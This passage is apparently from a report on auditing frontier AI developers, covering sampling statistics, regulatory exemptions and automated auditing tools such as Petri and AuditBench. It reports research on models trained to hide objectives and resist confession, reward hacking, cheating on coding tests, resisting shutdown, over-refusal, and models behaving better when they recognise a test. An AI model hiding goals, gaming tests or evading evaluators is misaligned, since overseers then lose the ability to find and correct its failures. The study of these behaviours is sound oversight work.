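Companies apply the test to one risk at a time, so a model could need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

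*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has few further duties for them, so most of the effort goes into the most capable model.

This is a sensible way to save work. Three models with nearly the same design and safeguards don't need three full investigations of the same danger, and the strongest is usually the one to worry about. But the company itself decides whether a model qualifies, and the third condition covers only *known* differences, so a company that looks less carefully can meet it more easily. The route for older models is also generous, because a model could become a reference without ever going through the full assessment. After release,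 companies normally have to give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. A "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from that too, so outsiders are less likely to find out if the company is wrong about it.

A regulator or lead auditor could reduce this risk with little extra work by picking a few exempt models each year and examining them in full. If those models were as safe as the companies claimed, the exemption would be easier to trust.

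### What happened when US auditors narrowed their work

US accounting regulators tried something similar nearly 20 years ago. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, led to audits of large companies' *internal controls*, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts right. These audits were expensive under the original rules, Auditing Standard 2, which Auditing Standard 5 later replaced. According to *沙賓法404條及審計準則第5號是否會減少內部控制揭露錯誤?*, a Taiwanese study of reporting errors under both standards, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, acknowledged the significant costs but believed the audits had improved financial reporting.

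In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the rules with Auditing Standard 5. Compliance Week reported that the board removed many of the detailed requirements and told auditors to work from the top down, starting with the largest risks. According to *The Effect of Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees*, policymakers expected lower costs, especially for smaller and simpler companies. Accountants were less sure that excessive auditing would stop immediately, because the new standard did not address their fear of being sued.

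Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, found that audit fees were lower on average under the new standard than under the old one. Fees also began to follow each company's risk of fraud, which they had not done before. This suggests that auditors moved their effort towards riskier clients, although fees don't directly measure what auditors examined.

The effect on quality is less clear. Acito and colleagues reported in 2014 that auditors were less likely to identify material weaknesses in companies' controls under the new standard. One possible reason is that auditors no longer focused their tests on some risky areas. But some of the weaknesses reported under the old rules may never have led to errors in companies' accounts, so part of the fall could be due to fewer false alarms. Companies may also have improved their controls after several years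 of audits.

The finding is still worrying for AI auditors. Researchers can check financial audits by looking for companies that received a clean report and later had to correct their accounts. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI audits, so if a narrower scope made auditors miss more problems, people might not find out until there was a serious accident.

### How a ranking goes wrong

Risk-based auditing depends on the ranking of risks, and there are several reasons to expect bad rankings in AI.

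Auditors tend to examine what is easy to document. Benchmark scores, for example, are easier to collect and defend than a judgement about whether managers listen to their safety staff. SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns of a related bias in finance, where auditors plan for honest errors and overlook fraud. Someone auditing an AI company could make the same mistake by testing whether a safeguard works without checking whether the company has hidden a system that lacks it.

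Random selection from the company's own list of systems won't find a hidden system, because it isn't on the list. The PCAOB makes the same point about unpaid bills. An auditor who samples the bills in a company's books can't find the ones that someone left out, and should instead check whether any later payments were for missing bills. An AI auditor could similarly start from records of computing use, pick some large jobs at random and ask which system each one belongs to.

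Companies also learn what auditors skip, and even an honest manager with too few staff will assign them to the work that outsiders are going to examine. Suppose that the company in the earlier example knows the auditor's ranking and so neglects the smallest surface, whose expected harm rises from 5 to 20. The split of time that was originally best now misses 22.1 units, more than the 20.1 that an equal split would miss.

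Auditors can respond by reserving some of their time for randomly chosen surfaces and not telling the company in advance which ones. In the 12-week example, though, spending two weeks on one random surface raises the missed harm from 12.6 to about 13.6 when the ranking is right, and from 32 to about 34.5 on average when it is wrong. The random check is therefore worth doing only if it changes what the company or the auditor does. It can make the company look after every surface, because any of them might be checked, and it can show the auditor that the ranking is wrong while there is still time to change it. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to reconsider their risk assessments when a sample turns up more errors than they expected, and AI auditors should adopt the same rule.

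New risks are the hardest to rank because there is no past record to go on. Random checks would have found the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment only if somebody had thought to list that environment as a surface to check.

Open-ended *red-teaming*, in which testers choose how to attack a system instead of following a fixed list, is more likely to find such problems. The European Commission's code requires some open-ended testing for each risk to find unexpected behaviour, and Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured red-teaming essential even where auditors follow a standard process. However, the results depend heavily on who does the testing, and a red team finding nothing is weaker evidence than a fixed test finding nothing, because readers can't easily tell what the team tried.

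Auditors also need permission to follow up on what they find, and METR's agreement with OpenAI restricted such follow-up. A contract could instead let auditors add surfaces during the audit, reserve a fixed amount of time for them, and provide a quick way to settle disputes about access. Without the reserved time, every new surface takes time from one the auditors had already judged important, so they will be reluctant to look for new ones.

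## How much testing a sound conclusion needs

Once auditors have chosen a surface, they have to decide how many tests to run on it. Suppose they send a coding agent 300 requests for attack code and it refuses every one. It might still comply with the 301st, but the auditors can calculate how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails on a share *p* of requests and the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, auditors look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

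(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

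The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this kind of result well. It found no false alarms in 20 trials, and it gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate instead of claiming that false alarms never happen.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests, so a perfect score puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time, and on the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, 12% of the time. So public benchmarks are big enough to rule out failures that happen once in a hundred requests, but not failures that are much rarer. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in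 10,000 means 100 failures a day, which might be tolerable for rude answers but not for weapons advice.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes many more tests. Kaur calculates that auditors need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A company that uses short benchmarks to show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code could easily miss a difference of that size.

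### Bounding 24 surfaces at once

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of bounds. Suppose the invented developer's 24 surfaces all have a failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

If auditors want 95% confidence that all 24 bounds hold, they can divide the permitted error equally among the surfaces, which leaves 0.05/24, or about 0.2%, for each. The number of tests per surface is then

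*n* ≈ −ln(0.05/24) / 0.01 ≈ 6.17 / 0.01 = 617.

This is called the Bonferroni correction. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same division to certify several families of rules for stopping a model's reasoning early. The correction works even if the surfaces tend to fail together, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

The total rises from 7,200 tests to about 14,800. But the number per surface grows slowly as surfaces are added, and with 40 surfaces it would be 668. A customer who uses only the chatbot can rely on its ordinary 300-test bound. The company needs the stricter bound to make a claim about every surface, or to advertise whichever ones happened to do best.

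### Examining only some of the surfaces

Running another 300 prompts may cost little, but a full examination of a surface takes weeks, so auditors may examine only a sample. Suppose 2 of the 24 surfaces have serious flaws and the auditors examine 6 at random. Even if they find every flaw on the surfaces they examine, the chance that both flawed surfaces are among the 18 they skip is

18/24 × 17/23 ≈ 55%.

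They would have to examine 19 surfaces to get this below 5%. Random sampling is much better at revealing widespread problems. If 12 of the 24 surfaces were flawed, a sample of six would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

In *stratified sampling*, auditors divide the surfaces into groups and sample from each. The invented developer has six systems with four surfaces each, so auditors could pick one surface from every system. If the two flaws are in random places, the chance of missing both is still 55%. Stratifying helps when flaws cluster. If the developer has neglected one system and all four of its surfaces are flawed, simple random sampling misses them all 29% of the time, while a sample with one surface from each system always includes one of them.

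*Risk-weighted sampling* examines a larger share of the surfaces that look dangerous. Suppose the auditors consider eight surfaces high-risk and examine four of those, plus two of the other 16. They miss both flaws 21% of the time if both are in the high-risk group, 44% if there is one in each group, and 76% if both are in the other group.

To estimate how many surfaces are flawed overall, the auditors must correct for the uneven sampling by counting each sampled high-risk surface as two surfaces and every other sampled surface as eight. If high-risk surfaces have more flaws, an uncorrected estimate would make the company look worse than it is.

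Auditors can also adjust the sample as results come in. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming framework, starts with broad coverage, then directs more of its testing at weaknesses found in earlier rounds while limiting near-duplicate tests. This probably finds more failures, but the share of its tests that fail can't be used as the failure rate for the whole surface.

### Picking the most informative questions

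Auditors can cut the number of questions on a surface with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. For a model of ability θ,

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

If *P* is that chance, the question provides *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*) units of information about the model's ability. This is highest when *P* is one half, because a question the model was almost sure to pass adds little information. An adaptive test picks the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability from the answer, and repeats.

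An early application, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), found that a fixed selection of 100 questions was enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with about 14,000. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) made the selection adaptive. The researchers calibrated the questions on results from 102 models and tested the method on six others at many stages of training. They then used results on one benchmark to predict how the models would rank on a related one. With ten questions, the predicted ranks were off by about 10 places on average, against 20 for a random selection. With 500 questions, they were off by 8.3 places against 9.1, so the method helps most when the test uses very few questions.

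Two studies in 2026 applied adaptive testing to safety. One, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), tried to reproduce the rankings from six safety benchmarks with fewer questions, aiming for a correlation of at least 0.9. The adaptive method needed six of the 5,694 questions on AIR-Bench 2024, and between 5% and 20% of the questions on three other benchmarks. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached the target with about 556 questions and the adaptive method hadn't reached it with 3,000.

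In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute to study 192 models on eight benchmarks. On several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. They also found that no single "safety ability" explained the results. For example, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a single safety score would hide important differences.

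### Why a good ranking can miss a dangerous failure

These savings apply to ranking models or estimating their average scores, but an auditor often needs to know whether a model ever gives a dangerous answer. For example, two models could give safe answers to the same 999 questions out of 1,000, while on the last question one refuses and the other explains how to make a nerve agent. Their scores would be 100% and 99.9%, so a ten-question test could estimate both scores almost perfectly without including the nerve agent question.

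Adaptive selection makes this omission more likely. If 99% of comparable models pass a question, it provides about 1/25 as much information as an equally discriminating question that half of them pass, so the method will usually select a different question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed questions that every model answered the same way, and Spagliardi and colleagues discarded those on which models differed little. Removing such questions is reasonable for comparing existing models, but a new model could be the first to fail one of them. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced graded judgements to "safe" or "unsafe", so a mildly offensive answer could count as much as a catastrophic one.

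Even if a model passed all ten questions in a random sample, auditors could only put an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. They could still use short tests to track a model during training and put the resources they save into a separate search for severe failures.

### Stopping early without cheating

Auditors may be tempted to stop when the results look good and keep testing when they don't. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary 95% bounds lose their guarantee when testing stops this way. Sequential tests avoid the problem by requiring evidence strong enough to account for repeated checking. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, compares this evidence to a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis being tested is true.

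Suppose a company claims that its agent fails once in 1,000 requests, and the auditors want to rule out a rate of 1% or more. They start with an imaginary $1. Each pass multiplies their money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and each failure cuts it to a tenth. If the true failure rate is 1%, the game is fair, because 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditors can therefore stop as soon as they reach $20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

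This takes about 331 passes in a row, slightly more than the 300 for a test of fixed length, but the auditors can keep going after a failure, which adds about 255 to the passes they need. The method saves the most testing on bad surfaces. If the agent fails 5% of the time, the second failure will come after 40 tests on average, and the auditors could then use a similar bet in the other direction to reject the company's claim.

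*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried sequential tests on services that secretly send some requests to a different model. The tests needed about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family and 68 to detect an unrelated one, with a detection rate above 99%. When the only difference was how random the model's answers were, the tests detected it less than 1% of the time within 200 queries. An auditor should report a test that ends without a detection as inconclusive, not as a pass.

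*agent-risk* (2026) presents a sequential test for changes to AI agents. The test limits the chance of certifying an agent whose harm rate is at or above the threshold, but it can run out of test episodes before reaching a conclusion.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million tries takes about three million tests without a failure, and none of these methods makes that easy. Researchers have tried to avoid running so many tests by measuring the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer as safe or unsafe.

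In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, used a small set of prompts to try to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. They measured the probability that each of 100 to 1,000 prompts would produce a harmful response, took the ten highest values, and fitted a straight line relating a transformed version of these values to the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extended the line to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

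For dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but needs grey-box access and misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later prompts would resemble the tested ones, and they checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

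In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used *importance sampling* to measure the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times more likely than it would be from the original model, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

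Angell and colleagues also showed that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer misclassified about 7.5% of prompts for the same model, and it recommends at least three answers per prompt.

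Importance sampling needs white-box access to alter the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces the kind of failure that the original is prone to. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving the model unaltered and shifting effort towards promising partly written answers, but it says the whole field is at an early stage. Realistic testing doesn't remove the need for such methods, because OpenAI's simulations of how people use its models also lose precision when a behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

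### When the numbers stop holding

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If 300 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth roughly

300 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 88

independent prompts. A clean run then bounds the failure rate at about 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide, but it shows why a report should state how the testers made their prompts.

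The report should also specify what it counted. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The company sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so Kaur could not calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

Test prompts may also differ from real ones. Kaur found that prompts in two attack benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Attacks shouldn't look like ordinary use, so this need not be a fault. But unless there is reason to think the test prompts resemble what a model will face, clean tests can't put an upper limit on its failure rate in use, however many are run. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do.

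Users who search for a failure are even harder to account for. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure on each attempt, someone who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one. They can also change the wording, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Once someone publishes a wording that reliably causes the failure, the old failure rate no longer describes how often users can cause it.

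A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could pass 30,000 as easily as 300. Item response theory can help somewhat, because a model that behaves unusually on only some questions may produce an improbable pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to catch at least 80% of such models while wrongly flagging 10% of normal ones. However, they had instructed those models to be extra cautious on some questions, and a model that hid its behaviour without instruction might be harder to detect.

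Adaptive tests also go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method treats questions as equally hard if none of the calibration models could answer them. It then can't distinguish well between newer models that can answer some of them. Testers therefore need to keep recalibrating with recent models, which uses up some of the savings.

For rare and severe failures, a skilled attack may provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's example, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure would provide the same strength of evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. The whole attack counts as one test, however many prompts the team sends, because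 each attempt builds on the last.

To use this method, auditors must know how often the team succeeds against models that have the dangerous ability and against models that don't. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models that could be used to measure the first rate, but almost none publish the result.

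## Using AI systems to carry out audit work

An *automated auditor* is an AI system that designs, runs or grades audit tests. Auditors can give AI systems four kinds of work:

- generating scenarios, which means inventing situations in which a model might misbehave;
- running them, by playing the user and simulating the surroundings while the model responds;
- grading the transcripts that result;
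- reading documents and logs that the company already has.

Most of the research is about scenarios and grading. There is less evidence on using AI systems to read documents and logs, apart from the Hugging Face investigation, where METR's AI readers made mistakes that people didn't notice at first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see. This would give auditors evidence they don't get now, but someone with permission to see the originals would have to check a sample of the summaries.

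### How Petri runs an audit

Petri is an open-source program that runs conversations with a model and grades them. Anthropic released it in October 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0 came out at the same time, and Meridian Labs' version history lists small updates up to at least 3.0.9. The UK AI Security Institute's red team now works on Petri too.

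Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* and Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describe how an audit works:

1. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to test. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hospital patient believes that their doctor is poisoning them. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds.
2. An "auditor" model turns the seed into a scene. It invents the user, writes the standing instructions for the target (the model under test) and makes up tools, such as an email account.
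3. The auditor model talks to the target for up to 30 turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tool the target uses. If the target refuses a request, the auditor model can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A "judge" model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned attempts, and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 qualities, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily).
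5. People sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

A full run typically takes a few hours. In Anthropic's first trial, five auditor models each ran 111 seeds on 14 targets, which produced 7,770 transcripts. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken one person 1,295 hours.

People still decide what to look for. Anthropic found that models were good at writing variations on a seed but not at inventing strategies from scratch, so Petri works best with specific instructions. It can find unexpected behavior within the scenarios people give it.

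A low score can also mean that the test failed, so some of the 38 qualities describe the audit rather than the target, such as whether the scene made sense or the conversation became repetitive. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these first. Otherwise an auditor could count a failed test as evidence of good behaviour. The judge model may also refuse to score a transcript, and recent versions of Petri then leave the score blank. Harmful content is presumably a common reason for refusing, so people should read those transcripts instead of dropping them from the average.

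Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's average score depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. An auditor can report that a new model deceived users less than the old one did with the same seeds and judge, but the score alone can't show that the new model is safe enough.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. After a person describes the behaviour, one AI agent studies the description, another invents many scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, another runs them, and a judge scores each transcript. Unlike Petri, Bloom doesn't go back and try again after a refusal, because that would distort the count.

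An auditor might use Petri to discover that a model sometimes resists being shut down and then use Bloom to find out how often. Version 3.0 of Petri includes Bloom, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*.

Using Bloom, Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to design and generate tests of four behaviours in 16 models. The tests comprised three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total.

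The results depend on the settings, though. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favour themselves in a comparison. The ranking changed considerably with the amount of reasoning the testing model did, although the same model was almost always the least biased. Two auditors could therefore rank the same models differently without either making a mistake, and readers might not know why unless both published their settings. Bloom is also a poor choice for checking whether code works or a proof is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

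### Experiments with planted problems

Researchers have tested automated auditors on models with planted problems, but the best-known experiment of this kind used human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), one team trained a model to have a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, where a model looks for ways to score well that its trainers didn't intend. Four other teams, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three succeeded. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

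Anthropic then gave the same model to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents from July 2025, each with a different job.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal in the model from the 2025 experiment | 13% of single runs; 42% when Anthropic pooled many runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
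| Red-teamer | Find unspecified problems through hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 planted behaviours, after people reviewed the transcripts |

The investigator tended to settle on an early idea and stick with it. Pooling many runs helped, but less than it would have if runs succeeded or failed independently. In that case, just four runs would include at least one success 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% of the time, about the same rate Anthropic got from pooling "many" runs. Either the runs tended to fail together or the pooling step sometimes discarded the right answer. Either way, auditors can't assume that many more runs will find what the first few missed.

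Anthropic had also used this model while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model. The investigator's successes relied on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which few outside auditors can use.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave

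14 behaviours × 2 ways of planting × 2 ways of training against confession = 56 models.

They then had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigate each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. A human team can't repeat an investigation once it knows the answer, so only automated auditors could be tested on this scale.

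| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting the model, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. After a successful run, an auditor might therefore have to check nine wrong leads along with the right one. The success rates also don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

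Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, on average across tools, with the easiest kind, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool raised the rate on the hardest models by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it. Nobody knows which kind a real problem in a frontier model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that real problems could be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a behaviour through narrow training leaves clear traces.

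In January 2026, Anthropic published another planted-problem test, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The saboteurs were overt, which presumably made them easier to catch than a model that hides its intentions.

### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

Some of the tools in AuditBench found good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations.

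One tool has the audited model continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. In two thirds of the runs where this tool was available, the agent never tried it. When a helper model wrote the prompts, the tool became the most successful one.

Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents that didn't. They identified a model that defers to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified one that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so agents that relied on the summaries spent much of their time on the wrong questions.

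The agent also sometimes misunderstood evidence it had seen. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable topics pointed directly to programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool helped with another model, which was biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

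A tool's results in a demonstration are weak evidence that it improves an audit, so auditors should test the whole arrangement, including the agent and the people who read its conclusions. More capable agents may narrow the gap between demonstrations and audits, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but the models under audit have also improved.

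### How well AI graders agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scorers most often on transcripts that were clearly fine or clearly bad. The few large disagreements involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

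This is encouraging, but Gupta and colleagues had improved the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of those two models, so other models might have done better with instructions suited to them. Forty transcripts are also too few to show how often a grader misses serious problems. Even if 20 had contained such problems and the grader had caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

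Some judges also give the same transcript different scores when they grade it more than once. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, but GPT-5's varied a lot. Consistent scores can still be wrong. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that a weak judge can produce enough noise to hide real differences between models, and recommends using the strongest judge available.

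### Screening 10,000 transcripts

A worked example shows how much time a grader can save. Suppose an audit produces 10,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain serious misbehaviour. An AI grader catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- bad transcripts flagged: 0.9 × 50 = 45;
- harmless transcripts flagged: 0.05 × 9,950 ≈ 498;
- total for people to read: about 540.

At ten minutes per transcript, people spend about 90 hours reading the flagged transcripts instead of 1,667 hours reading all of them. About 8% of the flagged transcripts are bad, so readers see 11 false alarms for every real problem. That could make them careless, much as food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations later in the day. The grader also misses five bad transcripts, so nobody reads them.

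Whether five misses matter depends on which problems the grader missed. Suppose 44 of the 50 bad transcripts contain flattery and six contain sabotage. A grader that caught all the flattery and only one case of sabotage would still have a 90% catch rate. Auditors therefore need a separate catch rate for each serious kind of problem.

The grader also can't detect a problem that the scenarios didn't elicit. If the scenarios elicit a particular problem 60% of the time and the grader detects it in 90% of those cases, the audit has a 54% chance of finding it, even if the people reading the flagged transcripts make no mistakes.

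### The case that automation removes the conflict

Coverage and quality compete because examining each risk surface takes some minimum effort. If AI systems did the work, another examination would mostly take computing time, and hundreds could run in parallel. Anthropic built its auditing agents partly because it feared that humans alone wouldn't keep up with the number of models and how much there was to check in each. On this view, auditors could examine all 160 of the invented developer's yearly surfaces thoroughly, and coverage and quality would no longer compete.

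This is plausible for some tests of how a model behaves in conversation, but for a whole audit it depends on several much less plausible assumptions.

The scenarios have to be realistic enough for the results to apply to real use. Early versions of Petri's auditor model asked leading questions and invented tools with vague names that no real company would use, which helped models recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added an optional filter that makes the auditor model rewrite anything implausible, and its developers also rewrote the seeds. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But Anthropic tuned the changes to reduce stated awareness, and it has no firm evidence yet about awareness that models don't state.

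In making the tests more realistic, Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A better score could therefore mean that a model behaved better or only that it didn't notice the opportunity, so auditors need to check whether it noticed.

*Petri Dish*, a newer add-on from Meridian Labs, avoids part of the problem by testing a model inside the real software that customers use for coding, such as Claude Code, with that software's real instructions and tools. This should help with coding agents, but it does nothing where there is no such software to plug into.

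The auditor, judge and target may also have the same blind spots, especially if one company trained all three. A judge might rate a behaviour as normal because it behaves the same way itself. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own developer. Comparing scores from different judges can reveal this kind of bias, but not a mistake that every judge makes.

It is also difficult to keep these audits independent, because Anthropic built the best-known tools and is one of the companies that auditors examine. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. The handover is an improvement, and anyone can read the code and replace the seeds. But an auditor who uses the standard seeds and scoring still largely adopts Anthropic's view of which behaviours matter. The models that act as auditor and judge also usually come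 from companies that are subject to audit.

Finally, much of an audit examines the company rather than how its model behaves in conversation. An AI system can search meeting records for signs that managers overruled the safety team, but it won't find a decision nobody wrote down. Staff may tell a trusted interviewer things they wouldn't type into a company system, and someone has to visit a data centre to check that the doors lock. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, which still leaves much of this work to people.

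The work that AI can't do limits how much time automation saves. Suppose a 12-week audit consists of seven weeks of testing models and five weeks of interviews, record reviews and site visits. If automation cuts the testing time by 90%, the audit still takes 5.7 weeks, so the auditors can do only about twice as many audits.

### Checking the automated auditor

Auditors can reduce some of these weaknesses, and the screening example shows how much each remedy costs.

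Auditors can use graders from several developers. Petri can rescore existing transcripts with a different judge without repeating the conversations, so adding a second grader takes relatively little compute. In the example, suppose a second grader is as accurate as the first but makes independent mistakes, and people read every transcript that either one flags. They would catch 99% of the bad transcripts and miss fewer than one on average, but they would have to read about 1,020 transcripts instead of about 540, which would take 170 hours. If both graders miss the same five bad transcripts, people do nearly twice the reading and find no more bad ones. Petri 2.0's published comparison used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Using different companies' models makes shared mistakes less likely, but they can still happen because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

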